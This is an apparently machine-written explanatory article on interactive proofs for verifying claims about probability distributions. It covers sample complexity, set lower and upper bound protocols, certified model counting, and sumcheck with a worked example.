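# Interactive verification of claims about probability distributions

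## What it means to verify a claim about a distribution

Interactive verification of distributions is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how a verifier with little data can check a claim about a probability distribution by questioning a prover who knows the distribution well but may lie. Chiesa and Gur gave the first definitions in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (2017). They combined distribution testing, the study of how many samples it takes to tell whether a distribution has some feature, with interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited resources sends random challenges to a powerful prover.

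Suppose a company is selling a collection of four billion purchase records, which it sorts into about a million types by product, region and the buyer's age. The company states that the entropy of its data is 18 bits. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Records spread evenly over 2^18 (about 262,000) types would have an entropy of exactly 18 bits. The company has a reason to exaggerate, because more varied data sells for more. A customer has drawn 4,000 records at random and wants to know whether to believe the figure. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) motivates the field with a similar imbalance between a company that has the money to learn a distribution precisely and users who don't.

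The customer can't check the claim by computing the entropy of the 4,000 records. They contain at most 4,000 different types, so the result is at most log₂ 4,000, just under 12 bits, even if the company is telling the truth. Better statistical methods exist, but they need more data. The customer would like to certify the claim, which means reaching a conclusion that holds whatever the company does. Estimating, by contrast, means inferring the answer from samples or from assumptions about where the data came from. Some statistical claims can be certified with modest resources, but for others the customer can only estimate.

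### Distributions, properties and distance

A distribution D assigns a probability D(x) to each outcome x in a set called the domain. N is the number of outcomes; for strings of n bits, N = 2^n. In the example, the outcomes are record types, D(x) is the share of records with type x, and N can be 2^20, or 1,048,576. The entropy H(D) is the sum of D(x)·log₂(1/D(x)) over all outcomes, and it lies between 0 and 20 bits when N = 2^20.

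A property is a set of distributions, such as all those with entropy 18, or the set whose only member is the uniform distribution. Much of the theory concerns label-invariant properties, which do not change when someone renames the outcomes. Properties defined by entropy are label-invariant, as are those defined by support size, the number of outcomes with probability above zero. For a label-invariant property, the verifier needs only the histogram, which records how many outcomes have each probability. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2023) gives a simple example of a property that is not label-invariant, that of producing only odd numbers.

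The usual measure of how far apart two distributions lie is total variation distance: the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the differences over single outcomes. With four outcomes:

p = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and q = (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10)
distance = ½ × (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.20

The event "the first or second outcome" reaches this maximum, with probability 0.70 under q and 0.50 under p. The distance also determines how well someone can tell p from q after seeing a single draw. Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between p and q, draws one outcome from the chosen distribution, and asks a friend which it was. The friend's best rule is to answer q on the first two outcomes and p on the others, which is right 60% of the time. For any pair of distributions, the best possible success rate is ½(1 + distance).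 *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) builds several protocols on this fact. The distance from a distribution to a property is its distance to the nearest distribution that has the property.

### What samples alone can tell

Without a prover, the easiest task is to estimate the probability of one event. *Hoeffding Inequality* (Weisstein) gives a bound for sums of bounded independent variables, which covers this case. If the customer uses the event's frequency in n samples as the estimate, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 samples. This number does not depend on N. With 4,000 records the margin is about 0.021, which is small enough for estimating the share of sales in one region. (If the event never occurs in the sample, a sharper bound applies,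 which matters for claims about rare failures.) For the probability of a single record type, the estimate is useless because the margin is more than twenty thousand times the average probability of a type.

Learning the whole distribution takes on the order of N samples. *A short note on learning discrete distributions* (Canonne, 2020) proves that this many suffice, using only Hoeffding's inequality. If the observed frequencies lie more than ε from the truth in total variation distance, then some event is overrepresented in the sample by more than ε. There are 2^N events, and each is overrepresented by that much with probability at most exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of samples. These probabilities sum to at most δ once n reaches (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²). For the million record types, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 35 million samples. With ε = 0.01 it is about 3.5 billion, roughly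 the size of the company's collection. No method does better by more than a constant factor.

Most questions about a distribution fall between these two. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) reviews the known sample requirements for questions about uniformity, entropy and support size. Canonne and colleagues review those for comparing two unknown distributions. The table treats the required accuracy as fixed, and its last column omits constant factors except in the first row.

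| Task without a prover | Samples needed | With N = 2^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate one probability to within 0.01, with 95% confidence | the same for every N | 18,445 |
| Tell the uniform distribution from those far from it | √N | 1,000 |
| Tell two equal distributions from two that are far apart | N^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Estimate entropy, support size or distance from uniform | N / log N | 76,000 |
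| Learn the whole distribution | N | 1,000,000 |

The fourth row requires many more samples than the second, although both can concern uniformity. A uniformity test is allowed to reject a slightly uneven distribution, but estimating the distance from uniform requires telling slightly uneven from very uneven, which is much harder. The customer needs the fourth row and has only about a twentieth of the samples it requires, before accounting for constant factors.

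### Completeness and soundness

Now let the company answer questions. It exchanges messages with the customer, who at the end accepts or rejects the claim. Two conditions define a valid protocol:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is far from true, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever strategy the prover uses.

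In Herman and Rothblum's protocol for entropy, the prover states a value k and the parties fix a margin σ. The verifier should accept if the entropy is k and reject if it differs from k by σ or more. If the difference is nonzero but smaller than σ, the verifier may do either. For example, with k = 18 and σ = 0.5, it may accept or reject when the true entropy is 17.7.

No protocol based on samples can close this gap entirely. Suppose D' has the property and the true distribution D is at a small distance δ from it. A batch of s samples from D is then at distance at most sδ from a batch of s samples from D'. A lying prover can behave exactly as an honest prover would if the distribution were D', and the verifier will accept with probability at least 2/3 − sδ. Soundness requires this probability to be at most 1/3, so δ must be at least 1/(3s). With 4,000 samples, δ must be at least 1/12,000.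 If the company has replaced one record in 100,000, the customer's sample contains a replaced record with probability at most 4%, and if it contains none, the customer cannot detect the change by questioning the company.

Real claims are seldom exactly true, so completeness can also be too strict. Tolerant verification accepts every distribution within some distance a of the property and rejects every distribution further away than a larger distance b. The protocols of Herman and Rothblum do this with resources that grow polynomially in 1/(b − a). Tolerant verification also lets a prover claim a distance as well as a property. To check the statement "the data are 0.2 from uniform" to within 0.05, the verifier sets a = 0.2 and b = 0.25, which catches a company that understates the distance by more than 0.05.

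The soundness condition covers provers with unlimited computing power, whereas an argument system only has to be sound against provers with bounded computing power. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) constructs argument systems, assuming there are hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

The guarantee holds only if the verifier's samples are independent draws from D. If the company picks the 4,000 records itself, the guarantee no longer holds. Canonne and colleagues see a practical obstacle to providing genuine samples, since a seller who gives a large one to every prospective buyer gives away much of the product. They suggest that the seller could commit securely to the data in advance, which becomes realistic when the verifier needs only a few samples.

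### Shrinking the error

Repetition quickly reduces the error probability of 1/3. The verifier runs the protocol m times in sequence, with fresh samples and fresh random choices, and accepts if a majority of the runs accept. An honest prover succeeds in each run with probability at least 2/3, so by Hoeffding's inequality it fails to win a majority with probability at most exp(−m/18). A cheating prover may adapt to earlier runs, but its chance of success in each new run is still at most 1/3, so the same bound applies to its chance of winning a majority. For an error of one in a million, 249 runs are enough.

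Repetition also works when the two acceptance rates are closer together. The verifier sets the threshold between them, and the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. If a protocol accepts true claims 55% of the time and false ones 51%, reducing the error to 1% takes about 5,800 runs. Canonne and colleagues prove the general result for runs in sequence, including protocols with several provers. Running all the copies at once would reduce the number of rounds, but the prover would see every challenge before answering any. Canonne and colleagues conjecture that the error still falls exponentially in this case if there is a single prover. Repetition doesn't help with claims that are neither true nor far from true, because a protocol may accept them at any rate.

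### Samples, conditional samples and circuits

The claims below differ mainly in how the verifier can access the distribution. With sample access, the verifier can only draw outcomes from it, as the customer does.

Conditional access is stronger. The verifier names a set of outcomes and receives a draw from D restricted to that set, or an error message if the set has probability zero. A common limited version allows ordinary samples and conditional draws from sets of two outcomes. If the verifier repeatedly names the pair {x, y} and gets x three times as often as y, then x is three times as probable, even if both are very rare. But as Biswas and colleagues point out, these ratios can't distinguish a distribution uniform over N^(1/4) outcomes from one uniform over √N outcomes, because both give a ratio of 1 for every pair of sampled outcomes. They prove that a verifier with pairwise access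 and no prover still needs on the order of N^(1/3) queries for some label-invariant properties. With a prover, a number of queries polynomial in log N is enough for every label-invariant property.

Circuit access means that the verifier holds the program that turns random bits into samples. The verifier can draw samples by running the program, which in principle determines every probability. Computing those probabilities may take too long, however, because a program with 100 output bits has up to 2^100 possible outcomes, and the verifier should finish in time polynomial in the number of output bits.

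### Private and public coins

*Toda's Theorem, Interactive Proofs* (Bun, 2023) uses an example with two burgers to explain why secrecy is useful. Peggy claims that the burgers differ, but Victor can't taste any difference. Victor secretly flips a coin to choose a burger, gives Peggy a bite of it, and asks her which one it was. If the burgers are the same, Peggy answers correctly with probability at most ½, whatever her strategy. If she could see the coin, she could answer correctly every time even if the burgers were the same, so the test would tell Victor nothing.

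Victor uses private coins. In a public-coin protocol, by contrast, the verifier sends only fresh random bits and keeps none of them secret, so its messages can't depend on its samples. The prover never sees the samples, and *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) notes that the whole conversation could take place before the verifier draws them. This helps when the samples are sensitive, because only the final verdict can leak anything about them.

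Chiesa and Gur prove that public coins are much weaker than private ones for verifying claims about distributions, whereas the two are nearly equal in power in ordinary interactive proofs, where prover and verifier both hold the full input. In every public-coin protocol for distributions, the number of samples the verifier draws, multiplied by the number of bits exchanged, must be at least on the order of the number of samples a tester would need alone. They also give a property that takes roughly √N samples to test alone, but that a verifier with private coins can check with a constant number of samples and on the order of log N bits of communication. *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* (Herman, 2024) gives a public-coin protocol for every label-invariant property. According to Du and colleagues, it uses about N^(2/3) samples, and nobody knows whether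 fewer would be enough.

### The price of a protocol

Five quantities matter when comparing protocols: the number of samples the verifier draws, the number of bits communicated, the number of rounds (a round is a message and its reply), the verifier's running time, and the amount of work an honest prover must do.

Some of these are easy to make small if others can be large. A verifier who ignores the prover and learns the distribution needs no communication but about N samples. Chiesa and Gur instead let the prover send a complete description of the distribution, with probabilities rounded to multiples of about 1/N. The verifier checks that the described distribution has the property, then tests whether its own samples fit the description. This takes one message and on the order of √N samples, which is the fewest any protocol can use for some claims, such as uniformity. The verifier has to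 read the whole message, which is about N log N bits long. That is under three megabytes for a million record types but more than five terabytes for 2^40.

Herman and Rothblum's 2022 protocol reduces samples and communication to about √N for all label-invariant properties, in a single round. The verifier's running time is also about √N for most properties of interest. But the honest prover's running time grew faster than any polynomial, at least as N^(log N). For N = 2^20 that is 2^400 steps, so a truthful company could never have produced its proof. A year later Herman and Rothblum cut the honest prover's time and samples to roughly N, up to logarithmic factors, which is close to what the company needs to compute the entropy itself.

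## The claim that a set is large, or that it is small

Suppose the verifier holds the program that generates the samples, and the program turns r random bits into an outcome. The probability of an outcome x is then the number of r-bit strings that produce x, divided by 2^r, so a claim that x is likely is a claim that this set of strings is large. The verifier can test whether a string belongs to the set by running the program on it. But if r is 100, it can't test all 2^100 strings, and random sampling is very unlikely to find a member of a small set. If 2^20 strings produce x, a random string is one of them with probability 2^−80.

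Finding the size of such a set to within some factor is called approximate counting. In the standard example, S is the set of satisfying assignments of a formula with n true/false variables, meaning the settings of the variables that make the formula true. Anyone can check a proposed member of S by plugging it into the formula. The protocols below also work if checking a member requires a short certificate from the prover, so they cover every set defined by a problem in NP, the class of yes/no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check.

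### Proving that a set is large

*Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser and Sipser, 1986) introduced a protocol for proving lower bounds on |S|, the size of a set S. Suppose the prover claims that |S| is at least 2^20, and the verifier should reject if |S| is at most 2^19.

1. The verifier picks a random hash function h, which maps every string to one of 2^21 values (21 bits), and a random target value y. It sends both to the prover.
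2. The prover looks for a member x of S with h(x) = y and sends it, with a certificate if necessary.
3. The verifier accepts if x belongs to S and h(x) = y.

The more members S has, the more of the 2^21 values they hit, and the more likely it is that the prover can answer.

The hash function must come from a pairwise independent family, which means that for any two different strings, all 2^42 pairs of hash values are equally likely. The verifier can build such a family from parities. For each of the 21 bits, it picks a random subset of positions, adds up the string's bits there modulo 2, and flips the result with probability ½. Two different strings differ in at least one position, and including that position changes the parity of one string but not the other, which makes their two hash bits independent.

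If |S| is at most 2^19, its members hit at most 2^19 of the 2^21 values, whatever h is, so the prover can answer with probability at most 1/4. If S has 2^20 members, each hits the target with probability 2^−21, and these probabilities add up to 1/2. This sum overcounts the cases where several members hit the target. There are fewer than 2^39 pairs of members, and each pair hits the target together with probability 2^−42, so the overcount is at most 1/8. An answer therefore exists with probability at least 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8. If S is larger, the same argument applies to any 2^20 of its members. *Lecture 20* (2025), from a course at the University of Illinois Chicago, shows more generally that if p = |S|/2^k for a k-bit hash, and p is at most 1, the probability lies between p − p²/2 and p.

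To distinguish a rate of 3/8 from 1/4, the verifier repeats the protocol and accepts if the prover answers more than 5/16 of the challenges. Both rates are 1/16 away from this threshold, so by Hoeffding's inequality 590 repetitions reduce the error to 1%. The verifier can send all the challenges at once, because whether a challenge has an answer doesn't depend on the others. For strings of 100 bits, the challenges take about 158 kilobytes and the answers at most 7. A claim of 2^80 members needs 81-bit hashes, which increase the challenges to only about 610 kilobytes.

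### Finer distinctions

A factor of 2 is often too coarse, but the verifier can detect smaller differences by applying the protocol to lists of members instead of single members. There are |S|^t lists of t members, so a small relative difference in |S| becomes a large one. To distinguish 2^20 members from 0.99 × 2^20, the verifier can use lists of 69 members, because 0.99^69 is just under 1/2. The claim is now that there are at least 2^1380 lists, so the hash has 1,381 bits, and 590 repetitions are again enough. For a margin of ε, the lists need about 0.7/ε members.

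*On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2005) describes a version in which the verifier uses a shorter hash, so that about k members of S hit the target, and asks the prover to list nearly all of them. The error is at most 9/(ε²k). For a margin and an error of 1% each, k must be nine million, whereas the 590 lists of 69 contain at most 40,710 strings in total. *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity* (Ilango and Lombardi) also reduces the dependence on ε from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. Its verifier uses a hash function to specify a huge number of blocks of about 1/ε strings each, and the prover points to a block that lies entirely in S.

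The saving requires much more work from the honest prover. In the simple protocol, a prover who can list a set of 2^20 members can answer by hashing each one. The finer version would require going through 2^1380 lists, which is impossible, so it is better suited to proofs in complexity theory, where the prover's work doesn't matter, than to a company with a data set.

### From private coins to public coins

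Goldwasser and Sipser needed the lower bound to show that secrecy adds little to ordinary interactive proofs. Bun turns the burger test into a protocol about two graphs (networks of points and links) that the prover claims differ by more than the names of their points. The verifier secretly picks one graph, shuffles the names of its points and asks the prover which graph it picked.

The prover can show that the two graphs are different with the lower-bound protocol, which does not require the verifier to keep a secret. Here the set contains every pair (H, π) in which H is a renamed copy of either graph and π is a renaming that leaves H unchanged. With n points, each graph contributes n! pairs. If neither graph is a renamed copy of the other, the set has 2·n! pairs. Otherwise, both graphs contribute the same pairs, so it has only n!. Showing that the set is large therefore shows that the graphs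 are different.

The general conversion rests on a similar count. If an honest prover usually convinces a verifier with private coins, then many sequences of coin flips lead to acceptance. The prover can't simply prove that there are many, because in the original protocol it has to choose its answer after seeing only the verifier's message, without the coins behind it. For a protocol with one message and one reply, the conversion works as follows:

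1. The prover groups the possible messages by how many accepting coin sequences lie behind each, and picks a group that accounts for a large share of the total.
2. It uses the lower-bound protocol to show that this group has many messages. The hash challenge selects one of them.
3. The prover replies to that message, then uses the lower-bound protocol again to show that many coin sequences produce the message and accept the reply.

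Longer protocols repeat this round by round, and the number of rounds hardly grows. Sudan and Glasser (2007) note in *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory* that the public-coin protocol can even accept true claims with certainty. Leshkowitz (2017) gives an alternative conversion that keeps the number of random bits the same up to a constant factor and takes on the order of r/log n rounds, where r is the number of random bits the verifier uses and n is the input length.

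This conversion doesn't work for a verifier with only sample access, for which Chiesa and Gur proved that public coins are much weaker. In step 3 the verifier has to recompute its message from the coins the prover names. If the message also depends on samples from an unknown distribution, the prover can name samples that would have produced it, but the verifier can't check how likely they were.

### Proving that a set is small

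The lower-bound protocol can't be reversed to prove that a set is small. If the prover sends no answer, the verifier can't tell whether no member of S hits the target or the prover is withholding one that does.

Lance Fortnow, and later William Aiello and Johan Håstad, found a way around this that works when the verifier already has a secret random member s of S. Suppose the prover claims that |S| is at most 2^20.

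1. The verifier picks a random 10-bit hash function h and sends h and h(s), but not s.
2. The prover sends a list of all members of S with that hash value.
3. The verifier accepts if the list has at most 1,365 strings, all of them belong to S, and s is among them.

If S has 2^20 members, about 1,024 share the hash value of s, and more than 1,365 do less than 1% of the time. If S has 2^21 members, about 2,048 share it. The prover has to leave out about a third of them, and since it doesn't know which one is s, it leaves out s about a third of the time. The proof requires three-way independence, so that the hash values of any two other members remain independent once h(s) is fixed. Random parities have this property too.

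Soundness requires that, given h and h(s), every member with that hash value is equally likely to be s. If the prover knows s, this is no longer true, and the prover can send s along with any 1,364 others. The verifier will then accept no matter how large S is.

The verifier can get such a secret by running a sampling program on a random string s to compute an outcome x. To the prover, s is then a random member of the set of strings that produce x. This lets the verifier test the claim that x has probability at most p, but only if it drew x itself. If someone else chose x, the verifier would have to find a random string that produces it, which may be infeasible. Even when the verifier drew x, it has only one secret for that outcome, and reusing it with a second hash function would reveal more of it to the prover.

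### Why "at most" is harder than "at least"

A better protocol is unlikely to remove the need for the secret. Suppose a constant-round protocol could prove upper bounds without the secret for every set with checkable members, even if it could only distinguish sizes that differ by a factor of a million. Take any formula and add 20 variables that have no effect, so that each satisfying assignment becomes 2^20 assignments. Then add one dummy assignment that always counts as satisfying. If the original formula is unsatisfiable, the new set has exactly one member. Otherwise it has more than a million. The protocol could therefore prove that a formula is unsatisfiable.

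Unsatisfiability is complete for coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short proofs. If it were in AM, the class of claims that a prover can establish in a constant number of public-coin rounds, all of coNP would be too. Bogdanov and Trevisan recall that the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes built on NP in which each contains the one before, would then collapse to its third level. Most complexity theorists believe that the hierarchy has infinitely many levels.

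The example also shows why an arbitrary member cannot replace a random one. The verifier knows the dummy assignment, but so does the prover, who can always return it.

Counting the strings outside S doesn't solve the problem either when S is small. Among 2^100 strings, the complements of a set of 2^20 and a set of 2^21 differ in size by about one part in 2^80, so the lower-bound protocol would need lists of about 2^80 strings to tell them apart. If S contains a sizeable share of all strings, the method works, but so does simple sampling. It is hard to check whether a small set, such as the set of inputs on which an AI model fails, is small enough. With many rounds instead of a constant number, a prover can establish an upper bound on the number of satisfying assignments of a formula, and even the exact number.

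### Likely outcomes and unlikely ones

For distributions, the asymmetry means that a prover can show that an outcome is likely but usually not that it is unlikely. Bogdanov and Trevisan faced this limit when they asked whether cryptography could be based on the hardness of NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on random inputs, while NP-completeness only concerns the worst inputs. A reduction could connect the two by solving any instance of an NP-complete problem with random-looking queries to an algorithm that works on most inputs. They prove that if such a reduction exists and chooses all its queries before seeing any answers, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to the third level.

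Their proof requires a verifier to estimate what share of the reduction's queries are light, meaning that the reduction generates them with probability below some threshold. The lower-bound protocol can show that a given query is heavy, but no good protocol can show that a given query is light. So the verifier generates many queries itself and keeps the random strings it used secret. The prover states how many strings lead to each query, and the verifier checks every number with both the lower-bound and the upper-bound protocol. In the upper-bound protocol, a prover who understates one number by a factor of 1 + ε may be caught with a probability of only about ε/6, but the verifier will almost certainly notice if the prover does this for many queries. The verifier therefore gets a reliable estimate of the share of light queries, although it can't be sure about any particular query.

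Watson (2013), in *The Computational Complexity of Randomness*, finds a similar divide for min-entropy, which is log₂(1/p) where p is the probability of the most likely outcome. Watson proves that deciding whether a given sampling program has min-entropy at most h or more than h + 1 is exactly as hard as deciding whether a set has at least K members or fewer than K/2.

One direction of the proof takes a formula with n variables and builds a sampler that picks a random assignment. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the sampler outputs a string of 2n ones, and otherwise it outputs 2n fresh random bits. The probability of the all-ones string is almost exactly the share of satisfying assignments, so more satisfying assignments mean lower min-entropy. The other direction uses lists again. For a sampler with m output bits, Watson counts the lists made up of an outcome and m + 1 random strings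 that all produce it. A single likely outcome contributes more to this count than all 2^m outcomes could if they were unlikely. Watson also shows that the problem is just as hard when each output bit depends on only three random bits. It is easy when each output bit depends on one random bit, and Watson leaves the case of two open.

A prover can therefore show in two messages that a random number generator has low min-entropy. But a buyer wants to know that the min-entropy is high, because methods that turn imperfect randomness into uniform bits need a lower bound on it. A constant-round proof of such a lower bound for every program would again put coNP in AM.

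### Counting with a solver

Upper bounds are difficult to verify because the prover may be dishonest. In 1983 Larry Stockmeyer showed that approximate counting is feasible with an NP oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers any question in NP in one step. For each k = 1, 2, 3, ..., the algorithm picks random k-bit hash functions and targets and checks with the oracle whether any member of S hashes to the target. The answer is nearly always yes for small k and nearly always no for large k. The value of k at which the answers change gives |S| to within a constant factor, and counting lists of members instead of single members makes the estimate as precise as desired. The algorithm can rely on a "no" because the oracle, unlike a prover, is always correct.

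In practice, a SAT solver, a program that searches for satisfying assignments, replaces the oracle. The leading approximate counter, ApproxMC, adds random parity constraints to a formula, each of which removes about half of the remaining satisfying assignments. It stops when few enough are left to list. If c assignments remain after m constraints, the estimate is c·2^m. ApproxMC repeats this several times and reports the median estimate. At its usual settings, the result should be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%.

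A bug in the solver could invalidate this guarantee. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, therefore treat the counter as an untrusted prover. They proved the algorithm's guarantee in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and built a checker, CertCheck, which tests every run. At the usual settings a run has nine rounds, and for each the counter supplies:

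- the number m of parity constraints;
- at least 73 satisfying assignments that remain after m − 1 constraints, to show that stopping earlier would have left too many;
- all the assignments that remain after m constraints, which must number fewer than 73.

CertCheck can test the assignments by plugging them into the formula. But to confirm that the last list is complete, it needs a proof that no other assignment satisfies the formula under those constraints. A separate solver generates this proof, and a formally verified program checks it. As before, a list of examples is enough to show that a set has at least a given size, but showing that it has at most that size requires a proof of unsatisfiability. Because that proof can be very long, the method doesn't contradict the argument about coNP.

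Tan and colleagues tested it on 1,896 benchmark formulas. The counter produced certificates for 1,202 of them, and CertCheck fully confirmed 1,018 of those, or 84.7%, within the same limits on time and memory. It ran out of memory on 138 and out of time on 46. On average, checking took 4.6 times as long as counting. They also found an error in the solver that its developers had missed in random testing, a slight bias in the random bits, and a missing condition in the published proof of the algorithm.

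The probability that CertCheck outputs a count off by more than a factor of 1.8 is guaranteed to be at most 20%, whatever the counter does. For a formula with 180 satisfying assignments, any count from 100 to 324 is acceptable. A single round fails with probability at most 36%, so by Hoeffding's inequality 119 rounds reduce the error probability to below 1%, but each round may require another proof of unsatisfiability.

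The guarantee assumes that the random bits come from a trusted source. A counter that could choose them might try many seeds until one gave a wrong count, and its certificate would still pass. Even with trusted bits, the 20% limits only how often a run produces a wrong count that passes, so the chance that a passed count is wrong can be higher. A dishonest counter could submit valid certificates only when the random bits gave a wrong count, and make every other run fail. All the counts it delivered would then be wrong, even though at most one run in five delivered any. A user should therefore treat failed runs as evidence against the counter. Certifying an approximate count without randomness seems to be much harder. Tan and colleagues point out that existing proposals need an oracle for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy and haven't led to practical tools.

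In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) extend the method to neural networks in which every neuron outputs a single bit. They count the inputs that differ from a given input in at most a certain number of bits and change the network's output. Some such inputs nearly always exist, so knowing how many there are is more informative than knowing that they exist. Translating the network into an ordinary formula produces an enormous formula, and the earlier tools certified only 4% of the counts in the benchmark. Their solver and checker, which handle neurons directly, certified 86% at the same settings and with the same reliance on trusted random bits. For exact counts, the tool *count-catcher* (2026) converts certificates into theorems in the proof language Lean, which removes the error probability.

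## The claim that a circuit accepts with an exact probability

The many-round protocol for exact counts can also verify the acceptance probability of a circuit that reads n random bits and outputs 1 to accept or 0 to reject. This probability is the number of accepted strings divided by 2^n, so for n = 3, a probability of exactly 1/2 means that the circuit accepts 4 of the 8 strings. The verifier needs no secret sample and can make all its random choices publicly.

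The protocol works on formulas, so the verifier first turns the circuit into a formula with as many satisfying assignments as the circuit has accepted strings. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard method, the Tseitin encoding, which adds a variable for the output of each gate. For an OR gate with inputs x and y and output z, the clauses (x or y or not z), (not x or z) and (not y or z) force z to equal "x or y". AND and NOT gates have similar clauses, and a last clause requires the circuit's output to be 1. The random input bits determine the value on every wire, so each accepted string gives exactly one satisfying assignment and each rejected string gives none. The acceptance probability is therefore the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n, where n is the number of random bits, even though the formula has more than n variables.

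### Sumcheck

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan invented the protocol, called sumcheck. In a step called arithmetization, it replaces the formula with a polynomial that equals 1 at every satisfying assignment and 0 at every other assignment. The count is then the sum of the polynomial over all inputs made of zeros and ones. The polynomial also has values at other inputs, such as x₁ = 10, and the verifier uses these to catch a false claim.

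Goenka and Jhanwar (2026), in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT*, write out the construction. "Not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause is false only if all its parts are false, so it becomes 1 minus the product of (1 − part) over its parts. The whole formula becomes the product of its clauses. For the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃), this gives

g = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₂ + x₂x₃)

All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so the numbers 0 to p − 1 form a finite field, where division by any nonzero number is possible. Suppose the prover claims that the sum of g is K. Both parties know the degree of g in each variable, which is at most the number of clauses that contain that variable.

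1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(X) in one variable. An honest prover computes it by putting X in place of x₁ and summing g over all 0/1 settings of the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that the degree of g₁ is not too high and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = K. It then picks a random field element r₁ and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that the sum of g with x₁ = r₁ equals g₁(r₁).
3. They treat x₂ in the same way. The prover sends g₂(X), the verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = g₁(r₁), and it sends a random r₂. They continue until every variable has a random value.
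4. The verifier computes g(r₁, ..., rₙ) from the formula and accepts if it equals gₙ(rₙ).

An honest prover always passes. If K is wrong, the true g₁ would fail the check in step 2, so the prover must send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most d₁ agree at no more than d₁ points, so r₁ is one of these points with probability at most d₁/p. Otherwise the new claim is also false, and the same argument applies to the next round. A claim that is still false at the end fails the last check. The total error is therefore at most the sum of the degrees divided by p, which is at most 3m/p for m clauses of up to three variables.

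Without the degree limit, the prover could send a polynomial that differs from the true one only at X = 0 and be caught only if r₁ = 0. The limit is also the reason for naming the wires. Converting a circuit directly, gate by gate, can double the degree at each gate, so 40 gates in a row can give a degree of 2^40.

The verifier needs few resources. For a formula with 100 variables and 420 three-variable clauses, the prover sends at most 1,360 field elements. With a prime just above 2^100, these take up about 17 kilobytes, and the error is about 10^−27.

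### A prover who claims five

In the example formula, x₁ and x₃ each appear in one clause and x₂ appears in two, so the degrees are 1, 2 and 1. Over the field with 101 elements, the error is at most 4/101.

An honest prover computes its first message by summing g(X, x₂, x₃) over the four settings of x₂ and x₃. If x₂ = 0, g equals X for both values of x₃. If x₂ = 1, g equals x₃. The sum is 2X + 1, which is 1 at X = 0 and 3 at X = 1, for a total of 4.

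A prover that claims the count is 5 can't send 2X + 1. It could instead send 3X + 1, which gives 1 + 4 = 5 and agrees with the true polynomial only at X = 0. The table shows the values for both provers when the verifier happens to pick 10, 5 and 20. All values are modulo 101.

| Round | Honest prover (claims 4) | Dishonest prover (claims 5) | Random value | Honest result | Dishonest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
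| 1 | 2X + 1 | 3X + 1 | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| 2 | 9X² − 28X + 20 | 10X² − 39X + 30 | 5 | 4 | 85 |
| 3 | 27X + 39 | 7X + 39 | 20 | 74 | 78 |

In each row, the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the result in the row above, so both provers pass every intermediate check. The verifier then computes g(10, 5, 20) = (−35)(96), which is 74 modulo 101, and rejects the claim of 5.

The dishonest prover in the table uses the best possible strategy. Its second message agrees with the true one at two points, 1 and 10, which is the most that degree 2 allows. It escapes detection if the first random value is 0, the second is 1 or 10, or the third is 0. This strategy succeeds with probability 1 − (100/101)(99/101)(100/101), or 3.9%, so the bound of 4/101 is almost exact. If the prime is 2^61 − 1 instead of 101, the error is below 2 × 10^−18. The prime must also be larger than 2^n so that different counts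 remain different after reduction, whereas modulo 3, for example, the counts 4 and 1 are equal.

### Quantum circuits as sums over paths

The output probability of a quantum circuit is also a sum that this protocol can check. Hadamard and Toffoli gates are enough for universal quantum computation. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1. A Hadamard gate replaces a bit a with a new bit b, which can be 0 or 1, and contributes a factor of 1/√2, or −1/√2 if a and b are both 1. A path is a choice of the new bit at every Hadamard gate, so a circuit with h Hadamard gates has 2^h paths, each with weight ±2^(−h/2).

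The amplitude of a final state is the sum of the weights of all paths that end in it, and the probability of that state is the square of its amplitude. Squaring a sum over paths gives a sum over pairs of paths. So the probability that the circuit accepts is 2^(−h) times the sum of the products of the two paths' signs, taken over all pairs of paths that end in the same accepting state.

Suppose two Hadamard gates act in a row on a bit that starts at 0, and call the new bits a and b. Two paths end in b = 1: the one with a = 0 has a plus sign, and the one with a = 1 has a minus sign. Their four pairs contribute 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the circuit never outputs 1. The two paths that end in b = 0 both have a plus sign, so their pairs contribute 4, and the probability of 0 is 4/2² = 1.

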